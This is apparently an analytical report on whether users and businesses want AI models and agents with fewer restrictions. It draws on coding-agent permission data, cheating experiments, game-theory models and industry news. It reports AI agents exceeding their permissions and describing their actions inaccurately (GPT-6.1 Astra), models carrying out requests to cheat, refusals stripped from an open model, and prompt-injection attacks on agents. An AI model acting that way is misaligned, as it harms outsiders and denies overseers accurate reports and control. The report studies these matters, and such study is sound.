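Some evidence shows businesses objecting to how restrictions are enforced. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. Customers objected, and Anthropic responded with a system that promises the same privacy as keeping no data, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Axios reports that Anthropic can still police malicious use under the new system.

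Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for business buyers, discusses both safety monitoring and the possibility that governments could see a company's data. A buyer worried about government access may prefer to run an open-weight model on its own machines, where the provider can't read its requests or withdraw the model. The buyer could then add its own limits, as abliteration.ai's customers can. So business demand may preserve some restrictions, but not necessarily the ones today's developers choose.

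### Why the lead doesn't show that buyers like restrictions

The companies with the strictest limits on dangerous uses also have some of the best models and the most money. This is partly because a developer has more reason to restrict a model that is very good at hacking. Anthropic added Fable 5's classifiers because the model was so capable. The strongest models therefore tend to have the most safeguards against hacking, and a comparison of sales could make those safeguards look popular even if every customer disliked them.

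Three invented users show how little can be learned from the fact that someone stays.

| User | Loss from refusals (q × l) | Benefit of restrictions (b) | Capability gap (g) | Switching effort (k) | Choice now | Choice if g falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the restrictions | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 1% | Stays | Stays |
| Hardly notices them | 0.5% | 0% | 10% | 1% | Stays | Stays |
| Dislikes them | 5% | 0% | 10% | 1% | Stays | Leaves |

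Each of the three users currently counts as one customer of the restricted developer. Their choices show only that, so far, having the better model and avoiding the trouble of switching have mattered more to them than the restrictions. The third user's preference would become visible only when the gap in capability closed, so the restricted developers' present lead can't settle how they would do against equally capable rivals.

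Anthropic's paired models nearly remove the confusion, because they have the same capability and price and differ only in their safeguards. But customers can't choose freely between them. Organisations have to qualify for Mythos 5.1, and those that do qualify because they have work that Fable 5.1 blocks. A better test would give approved customers both versions for all their work and record which one they used for ordinary tasks that neither blocks. If they chose the restricted version for its own sake, perhaps because they trusted it more with access to their systems, that would be evidence that b is above zero.

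## Demand for AI agents with fewer restrictions

An agent can delete a database or send an email in its user's name, so developers have more to restrict in an agent than in a chatbot. A coding agent may ask before deleting files, decline to break into a stranger's server, and refuse to help train a rival to the model it runs on. These restrictions protect the user, the server's owner, and the developer respectively, and users have different reasons for wanting each one removed.

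### Whom a restriction protects

| Protects | Example | What the user gains without it | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Asking before deleting files | Fewer interruptions | The user |
| Outsiders | Not deceiving a supplier or breaking into a server | Profit at someone else's expense | The outsider |
| The developer or the law | Not using the model's answers to train a rival | Uses that the developer or the law forbids | The developer, or whoever the law protects |

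The selection argument is mainly about conduct restrictions, which are the restrictions that protect outsiders. The fact that someone has dropped one kind of restriction is little evidence that they would drop another. A programmer who turns off approval prompts because they slow her down might still object to her agent lying to her clients, and a salesman who would like his agent to lie might still want to approve every email it sends.

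In the switching condition, a restriction that prevents accidents on the user's own machine increases b. A restriction that stops her agent from cheating a supplier increases b only if the cheating would have harmed her, for example through a lawsuit or a damaged reputation.

Some actions fall under more than one heading. For example, an agent that publishes a company's customer records harms both the company and its customers.

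### How often people let coding agents act without approval

The best data on restrictions that protect users come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Its default settings used to require approval for each action. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40% of sessions.

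Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic warns that some of it may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit them as they get to know the product, according to The Greek Courier's copy of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked working with the agent may also have stopped before reaching 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user, averaging about five a day.

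In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more recent figures. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

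Users who see permission prompts approve 97% of them, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole job. They seem willing to supervise the agent when a question deserves their attention, but most individual permission requests apparently don't.

### What users want instead of approval prompts

Approval prompts also protect users poorly. Anthropic had an outside company give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six commands that the check missed.

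These testers knew they were being evaluated and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the automated check it was testing. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

An example with made-up numbers shows why a careful user might still turn the prompts off. Suppose her agent asks for approval 100 times a day, each answer takes five seconds, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous command every 100 days on average. If she catches 13.6% of them, she prevents one accident about every 735 days, and answering prompts over that period takes her about 100 hours. A check that catches 89% prevents one about every 112 days and takes almost none of her time.

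In August 2026 Anthropic made this automated check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. A classifier reviews each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

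Auto mode interrupts people much less but still provides some protection. While it is on, it ignores users' broadest permission rules, so some people get more checking than before. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. It also warns that skipping checks altogether sometimes leads to deleted production resources.

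Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The engineers evidently wanted fewer interruptions, and auto mode provided that while keeping the checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work they did in each mode.

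### Whether people ask agents to cheat

The best evidence on whether people want agents that harm outsiders comes from experiments in which people could tell an agent to cheat. Turning off approval prompts reveals little about that demand. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, mostly with samples that resembled the US population.

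In their basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Someone who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 gained four cents. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting all sixes earned 25 cents more than reporting honestly.

The 597 participants in the first study either reported the rolls themselves or told a simple program how to report them. Of those who used a program, some wrote a rule for each number, others chose example data for it to learn from, and the rest set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could report the rolls themselves instead. For the second study, the table's program results include only people who used a program.

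| Method of reporting | Honest participants | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing a rule for each number | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing example data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a goal | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can profit without spelling out the lie. Their way of counting exaggerates the drop. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the "maximize accuracy" end, counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had only a 14% chance of being counted as honest. But the main results also held when they analyzed the numbers people reported instead of classifying each person as honest or dishonest.

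The second study is more informative about demand. Programs that took vague instructions didn't attract more users, although Köbis and colleagues had expected them to. About 53% of participants chose the program when they had to write rules, 51% when they could choose example data and 50% when they could set a goal. The chance to cheat without saying so did change what people asked for.

People instruct today's agents in ordinary language, so another study asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a human and a machine. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Most people asked for honesty even though cheating carried no penalty.

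Human and AI agents differed much more in their behavior than in the instructions they received. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused such requests, although they would have earned more by complying.

A tax game gave similar results. In it, 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and then told an agent how much of their earnings to declare. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, so cheating reduced the donation. The models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across both games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating.

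A company that replaces an employee with an agent may therefore lose refusals that came from the employee rather than from a developer's restrictions. These results also help explain why so little demand is visible for agents without conduct restrictions. The mainstream models in these experiments already cheated in small matters when asked, so users who wanted this had no reason to look for a less restricted product.

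### What guardrails did

Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages: a general reminder about honesty and harm, a statement that misreporting this particular result was dishonest, or an explicit ban on misreporting it. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received and wherever the message appeared. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's request. In the tax game, the milder messages at the end of the request also usually stopped the cheating, except with Llama.

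A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, but an employer or developer could have software add it. The ban would have to name the particular kind of cheating, so someone would need to anticipate each way an agent might cheat, which is difficult for an agent that handles many kinds of work. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### Choosing between honest and dishonest agents

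In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This is the clearest evidence here that some users want an agent without conduct restrictions. However, participants earned more with a dishonest agent and faced no angry supplier or lawsuit, so b is close to zero in the switching condition.

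The result fits an older experiment described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022). People who picked an agent to divide money for them tended to choose the agents that gave away the least. The same paper cites research in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. If that pattern holds, people may be more tempted to cheat as suppliers and customers start using agents too.

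The paper's own experiment, however, found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. It used a collective-risk game, in which everyone risks a loss if the players contribute too little to a common fund. A selfish agent can therefore hurt its own user, which isn't true in the die-roll task. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest and cooperative.

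An agent's value to its user also depends on how other people respond to it. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), experts knew more than their customers about what the customers needed, as a mechanic does about a car. The experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, such as earning the most for the expert or taking the customer's interests into account. Customers were more likely to approach the experts when they could see the objective. When it was hidden, experts who could choose a less selfish objective did not attract more customers than a purely self-interested model did. Giving an agent a considerate objective may therefore bring an expert more business, but only if customers can see that objective.

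### Ajax

Some developers already offer less restricted agents to the public. In October 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie unveiled Ajax, an always-on assistant that runs on a home computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, Ajax is a version of Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B model that searches the web and handles email and calendars inside Odysseus, a workspace PewDiePie launched in May.

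PewDiePie removed the model's refusals with an open-source tool called Heretic, as many makers of uncensored chat models do. Ajax's web page advertises a "freer, less restricted AI experience" but includes a request to use it responsibly. PewDiePie says he drew the line at harming oneself or others. On his lawyer's advice, he also says that Ajax is "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". Tom's Hardware says the real limits are unclear. The request for responsible use doesn't prevent misuse, but it suggests that PewDiePie doesn't want to sell Ajax as an agent for harming people.

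Removing refusals may not change much about the jobs Ajax is advertised for, because models seldom refuse to search the web or add an appointment to a calendar. Removing them also doesn't determine whether Odysseus asks before it sends an email, because the software around a model can require approval even when the model doesn't refuse. Many users may choose Ajax mainly because it is private and runs at home. There are no public user figures, and PewDiePie says nobody donated training data when he asked fans for it.

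PewDiePie's dispute with OpenAI concerned a restriction that protects the developer. OpenAI banned him twice while he was making Ajax, and its email gave distillation as the reason for one ban. He replied that AI companies had built their own models by "stealing all of our data". He objects to OpenAI's restriction but says he keeps some limits on harm to other people. The Pentagon, by contrast, demanded that Anthropic drop its own rules but left legal restrictions in place.

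An always-on assistant also needs protection from the material it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in an email or web page to make an agent send out private data. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each repeated ten times. They succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the user's computer, but only 5.83% of the time when an automatic review checked its actions. Removing the review to avoid interruptions would have more than tripled the number of successful attacks. Attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, even without extra checks. The test did not include Ajax, and removing a model's refusals may or may not make it easier to hijack.

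### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, partly to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, with less human help. In late September it shelved the release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

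Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles without exceeding its permissions.

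People who want an unrestricted agent usually want one that does whatever they tell it to, including respecting the limits they set. An agent that exceeds those limits is less obedient, even if it refuses fewer requests, and could easily be a worse product for its user.

Suppose a cautious agent finishes 80 of every 100 tasks, while a persistent one finishes 90 but exceeds its permissions once and causes damage equal to the value of 20 tasks.

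| Agent | Who bears the damage | Value to the user per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No damage | 80 |
| Persistent | The user | 70 |
| Persistent | An outsider | 90 |

The user should prefer the cautious agent if the damage falls on her, but she gains by using the persistent one if the damage falls on someone else and never comes back to her. If inaccurate reports hide the damage, she will think the persistent agent is worth 90 in either case, and competition may reward that agent until she finds out.

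OpenAI's decision shows that a developer will hold back a more capable agent for exceeding its limits, but it doesn't show what customers would have chosen. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the company was under close scrutiny. Under less scrutiny, it might have released the same model, and customers might have bought it.

The same habit of pushing through obstacles can endanger outsiders. Mint reports that AISI found in simulations that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than OpenAI's older models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Customers who insist on agents that stay within their instructions would therefore also protect outsiders, except from attacks that a customer orders. Outsiders may, however, refuse to deal with agents they don't trust.

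## Restrictions that protect other people

Most of the demand measured so far is for text and images that only the user sees. An agent that bargains with suppliers or works on other people's servers affects someone else, which both strengthens and weakens the user's reasons for wanting a restriction removed.

An agent that cheats suppliers can save a business money. Nearly every business would like to pay its suppliers less, while most customers don't want erotic stories, so demand for agents that are allowed to cheat could be much broader than demand for uncensored chatbots. But a restricted agent can also benefit the business using it, because a supplier who knows that the agent can't lie to her may check its claims less carefully or offer better terms. Chat data can't show this benefit, because generating an erotic story doesn't depend on another party's cooperation.

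Suppose, with invented numbers, that lying about a rival offer would save a firm $500 in one negotiation out of 20, or $25 per negotiation on average, and that a supplier who knows the agent can't lie saves $40 on checks and passes the saving on to the firm. The firm then does $15 better per negotiation with the restricted agent. If only half of its suppliers know about the restriction, the average saving falls to $20, and the firm does $5 better with an agent that lies. In the switching condition, the $25 is q × l, and the saving on checks is part of b.

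### A game between restricted and unrestricted agents

People have long made themselves trustworthy by limiting their own options, for example by posting collateral or putting money in escrow. Ao and Wu treat using a restricted agent as another way to do this, one that doesn't require a matching promise from the other side. Their model uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs in their example.

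| Your choice | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

You earn more by defecting, whatever the other person does. But you each earn 1 if you both defect and 3 if you both cooperate.

The population contains two types of people. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get a satisfaction bonus of 3 when both sides cooperate, which makes mutual cooperation worth 6 to them, more than the 5 from cheating a cooperator. (Ao and Wu call this bonus b, which is different from the b in the switching condition.) Nobody can see anyone else's type, but everyone knows x, the share of conditional cooperators.

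Without AI, a conditional cooperator has to guess what the other person will do. If the other person cooperates with probability p, she expects 6p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) from defecting, so she cooperates only if p is at least 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so cooperation requires x to be at least 1/2. Below that, everyone defects and earns 1.

Each person now chooses an AI agent to play for them. The moral AI can only cooperate, which this report calls a conduct restriction, while the unconstrained AI leaves both choices open. Both AIs are free, and each person sees which one the other has chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI therefore knows it will cooperate, so she cooperates too.

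The first person to adopt the moral AI gets 6 from each conditional cooperator she meets and 0 from each selfish person, for an average of 6x, where x is the share of conditional cooperators. Keeping the unconstrained AI would give her 1, so adoption starts once x is above 1/6.

A large share of conditional cooperators keep the unconstrained AI. When conditional cooperators are 40% of the population (x = 0.4), the moral AI is worth 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 to each of them. A cooperator who keeps the unconstrained AI gets 6 from everyone who has the moral AI and 1 from everyone else, which averages 1 + 5y, where y is the share of all people who have the moral AI. The two choices are equally good when y = 0.28, so 28% of everyone, or 70% of the conditional cooperators, choose the moral AI. At x = 0.2, the same calculation gives 4% of everyone, or 20% of the conditional cooperators.

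Selfish people never choose it. At x = 0.4, one who did would earn 1.2, while the unconstrained AI earns him 2.12.

### Why the moral AI loses its users

Ao and Wu then let the mix of types change slowly, with the type that earns more becoming more common. Earnings include only the payoffs in the table, not the bonus.

| Share of conditional cooperators (x) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
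| Cooperators who choose the moral AI | 70% | 53% | 20% | 0% |
| Everyone who chooses the moral AI | 28% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Earnings of a cooperator with the moral AI | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | – |
| Earnings of a cooperator with the unconstrained AI | 1.56 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Average earnings of cooperators | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Earnings of a selfish person | 2.12 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

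A selfish person earns 5 whenever he meets a moral AI, which can't retaliate. Selfish people therefore become more common and conditional cooperators rarer, which makes the moral AI less attractive to the cooperators who remain. Adoption falls toward zero as x approaches 1/6. The cooperators survive but go back to defecting.

Ao and Wu call the moral AI self-liquidating. In their model, the restriction is the only reason to choose the moral AI, and once it produces cooperation, selfish people can exploit those who cooperate. Hendrycks also expected restricted agents to lose, but on the grounds that restrictions make them less useful.

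At x = 0.4, even the people being exploited earn more than the 1 they would have earned without the moral AI. The harm comes later, as x falls. Without the moral AI, x could still fall from above 1/2, because conditional cooperators can cooperate there and selfish people can exploit them. But it would stop at about 1/2, since below that everyone would defect and earn the same. With the moral AI, x keeps falling to 1/6, even if it started above 1/2.

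### Hidden restrictions, leaky restrictions and the right to refuse

A supplier often won't know which agent she is dealing with. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do. A supplier might also recognise a model from its writing style, though not reliably.

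Ao and Wu extend the model to cover hidden restrictions, restrictions that sometimes fail, and people who can refuse a match. Applying their formulas to the same payoffs gives the following results.

| Version of the model | Who chooses the moral AI at x = 0.4 | Value of x at which adoption ends |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% of cooperators | 16.7% |
| Each side sees the other's AI half the time | 33% of cooperators | 33.3% |
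| The restriction fails 10% of the time | 83% of cooperators | 15.5% |
| People can refuse, and everyone insists on the moral AI | Everyone | Never |

Poor visibility immediately reduces demand for the moral AI, because its user must cooperate even with people who don't know that she will. Selection then stops sooner and leaves more conditional cooperators in the population, but the moral AI still ends up with no users.

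Occasional failure makes the moral AI more attractive to users. The other side knows that the restriction fails 10% of the time but can't tell when, so conditional cooperators still cooperate, and the user sometimes gets to defect. A restriction with a few known jailbreaks could therefore attract more users than a perfect one. This holds only for small failure rates (under a third with these payoffs), because conditional cooperators have little reason to trust an agent whose restriction often fails.

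The outcome changes most when everyone refuses to deal with unconstrained agents. A selfish person then needs the moral AI to trade at all, so selfish people and conditional cooperators both adopt it. Both earn 3, and selection between them stops. This works even if only 1% of people are conditional cooperators. It is the paper's most encouraging result for restricted agents, because demand for them no longer depends on users having a conscience.

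However, people may not use their right to refuse. Suppose refusing a match gives a payoff of 0.5. At x = 0.4, with 28% of people using the moral AI, one unconstrained user in six is a conditional cooperator. A cooperator with the moral AI therefore expects 6 × 1/6 = 1 from dealing with an unconstrained user, which is more than 0.5, so she accepts the match. Selfish people then continue to exploit her. The model allows both outcomes and doesn't determine which one a real market would reach. A large marketplace that admitted only verified agents could presumably shift the market toward refusal.

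### How well the model fits real agents

The most important assumption is that selection ignores the bonus. If the bonus were money, conditional cooperators at x = 0.4 would earn 2.4 and selfish people 2.12, and cooperators would stay ahead as long as anyone used the moral AI. Mutual cooperation would then pay better than cheating a cooperator, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. A lot of ordinary business may be like this, because well-treated suppliers offer better terms next time and cheated ones may sue.

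Random one-shot matching also describes most trade poorly, since firms choose their suppliers and often keep them for years. Suppose people met someone with the same kind of AI a fraction r of the time and a random person otherwise. At x = 0.4, with adoption held at 28%, a user of the moral AI would earn 3r + 1.2(1 − r) and a selfish person would earn r + 2.12(1 − r). The moral AI's users catch up once r reaches about 0.32. Repeated dealing would help them too, but it could also make the restriction less necessary, because a firm that wants to protect its reputation has a reason not to cheat, whichever agent it uses.

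The moral AI has to cooperate with everyone, even people it expects to cheat, but a real restricted agent doesn't need to be that naive. An agent that won't lie to suppliers can still demand payment on delivery or turn down a suspicious offer. Ao and Wu cite earlier work by Tennenholtz in which players submit programs that can read each other before acting. Such programs can sustain cooperation even when the game is played only once. An agent that cooperated only with agents it could verify would be much harder to exploit, though it would need a reliable way to verify them.

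Verification also matters because the theoretical model assumes that nobody can lie about which AI they use. A selfish person who chooses the moral AI to pass for a cooperator must therefore accept its restriction. In reality, he could remove the refusals from an open-weight model and claim that it was the original. If enough people did so, counterparties would stop trusting the claim, and honest users would lose the benefit of their restrictions.

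It is also doubtful whether preferences evolve according to earnings. People don't usually become selfish because a selfish neighbour got rich, and when their preferences do change, it may take a generation. The idea fits firms better, because profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones close. But Ao and Wu specify only the direction of change, so we can't tell from their model whether restricted agents would lose their users in two years or fifty.

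Finally, both AIs in the model are free and equally capable, so it describes a market where the capability gap has closed and restricted agents would have to survive on the value of the restriction alone.

### Buyers who don't bear the harm

A supplier can reward an honest agent with better terms, but the owner of a server that an agent breaks into has no deal to withhold. The benefit in Ao and Wu's model therefore doesn't extend to restrictions that protect bystanders.

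Bribery shows the same difference. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, separates bribes that cheat the government from bribes that cheat the person paying. An importer who bribes an official to avoid a tariff gains from the bribe, so neither reports it. Someone who must pay a bribe for a permit she was already entitled to has good reason to complain. Similarly, a supplier who catches an agent lying will object, but two firms whose agents agree to hide a sale from the tax authority will both keep quiet. Restrictions that protect bystanders therefore have to rely more on law, or on buyers and sellers who care about strangers.

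Some buyers care about harm to other people. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and reduce the harm. In their Swiss study, many buyers and firms persistently preferred to avoid the harm, and the less harmful products stayed on the market at a premium. Paying that premium is better evidence of concern than a survey answer, because the buyer gives up money to protect someone else. More competition among sellers did not reduce this concern, according to Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*.

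In the switching condition, such buyers have a positive b even though the restriction protects someone else. But the laboratory result probably overstates how much users of agents would pay to protect outsiders. A laboratory buyer knows which product does the harm, while someone who tells an agent to get the best price may never learn how the agent got it. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people also cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal.

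People also care less about a harm when they think it will happen anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which a person could take €10 or save a mouse. In another version, the mouse could be saved only if eight people all gave up €10, and many more people took the money. A firm may likewise reason that if its agent doesn't exploit a weakness in a competitor's system, somebody else's will.

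Concern for outsiders may rise with income. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber raised consumers' incomes and found that the share of socially responsible purchases increased. Shleifer expects that, in the long run, competition will make societies richer, and that richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct and enforce it better.

No single experiment of this kind can settle much. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, combined 45 experimental designs on the question and found that results varied between designs much more than chance would explain. A firm's choice of a purchasing agent differs more from any of these experiments than the experiments differ from one another.

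### Whether competition wears down sellers' ethics

The developers who sell agents may also care about outsiders. Shleifer disagrees with Dewatripont and Tirole about whether competition makes sellers act less on that concern.

Shleifer treats ethical behaviour as something an owner buys more of when he is richer. A firm that cuts its costs by hiring children can lower its price. Its competitors have to match that price, so their owners earn less and can afford less ethical behaviour. Some then hire children too, and others may go out of business. He describes the same pressure in corruption, executive pay, accounting tricks and the commercial activities of universities. He argues from reasoning and examples, and notes that conduct people condemn is not always inefficient.

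He also thinks moral pressure works best on companies with profits to spare. Protesters could discourage Nike from using child labour because its brand earned it extra profit. For the same reason, a large AI developer with a strong brand may be able to keep an unpopular restriction, while a start-up selling nearly identical agents at cost could not.

Dewatripont and Tirole find that under certain conditions, the intensity of competition makes no difference to how ethically a firm behaves, even if its customers benefit from unethical behaviour. Let a be how ethically the firm behaves, W the good this does per unit sold, and α the weight the owner gives to that good compared with profit. Let c be the cost of making a unit, and φ the reduction in what customers will pay for it. The owner chooses the a at which

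αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The marks mean "the change from behaving slightly more ethically". The left side is what the owner feels he gains from slightly more ethical behaviour, and the right side is what he loses by it. The number of competitors doesn't appear on either side.

Suppose a rule against lying makes an agent worth $2 a month less to each customer, and the developer values preventing the resulting harm at $3 a month per customer. The developer can keep the rule, cut the price by $2 and lose no customers. By its own valuation, it gains $1 a month per customer, whether its profit on each was $10 or $4 before the cut. Stronger competition makes customers more likely to leave over the rule, but it also reduces the profit lost with each one. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, these two effects cancel exactly.

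The result fails if the developer can't cut its price. A developer that makes only $1 of profit per customer would lose money on every sale after a $2 cut. Character.AI was losing money on its average user, so it had no profit to give up. A free assistant can't become cheaper either, although its developer could compensate users with higher usage limits, for example. When prices are fixed and customers gain from unethical behaviour, more competition does make firms less ethical.

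When competition becomes intense enough, firms with stronger ethics behave like the least ethical profit-making firm, because otherwise they couldn't cover their costs. Even then, employees who accept lower pay to work for an ethical firm make a difference, since they reduce its costs. Dewatripont and Tirole cite research by Arnould and colleagues in which not-for-profit hospitals put more weight on financial results when they faced more competition from for-profit ones.

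Their result also assumes that the owner's concern grows with the number of units sold. A developer might instead refuse on principle to sell an agent that lies, regardless of how many it would sell. Competition that increased the developer's sales would then put more money at stake and make the developer more tempted to give in, while competition that reduced its sales would make refusing less costly.

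Shleifer therefore agrees with Dewatripont and Tirole that firms with no profit to spare will struggle to remain ethical. They disagree about firms whose profits are shrinking but still positive. Shleifer expects owners to spend less on ethical behaviour as they get poorer, while Dewatripont and Tirole assume that owners trade profit for ethics at a fixed rate, however much they earn. For AI agents, this makes profit per customer at least as important to watch as the number of competing developers.

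### Observations that would test the claim directly

The most direct test would be to offer businesses the same agent at the same price, with and without a rule against misleading counterparties, and record which version they used for negotiations. Large developers are unlikely to advertise an agent that lies, but many let business customers write part of an agent's instructions, so these developers could count how often customers removed a default rule against deception. Some customers would remove the rule only because it blocked harmless work, so removals would be most informative where the customer stood to gain from lying.

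A second experiment would test whether counterparties reward restrictions. A company could tell a random half of its suppliers that its purchasing agent can't misstate facts, have an independent body confirm this, and compare prices, time spent on checks and the share of deals completed between the two groups. If the informed suppliers offered no better terms, the main benefit in Ao and Wu's model would be missing in practice. If they offered better terms, the company could compare the gain with what lying would have earned, as in the $25 and $40 example.

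Marketplaces could provide evidence on refusal to deal with unrestricted agents. If a marketplace began admitting only agents with verified restrictions, the volume of trade before and after would show whether buyers and sellers stayed, and whether users of unrestricted agents switched to restricted ones to get back in. Researchers could also count how many sellers on open marketplaces already turn away agents they can't identify.

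None of these tests would detect whether restricted agents disappear because the firms using them go out of business. Detecting that would require a study that follows similar firms for several years, some with restricted agents and some without, and compares their growth and closures, including the effects of fines, lawsuits and lost partners. The study should record harm to counterparties separately from harm to bystanders, because firms whose agents cheat suppliers may lose those suppliers, while firms whose agents harm people who never find out could keep growing until a regulator notices.
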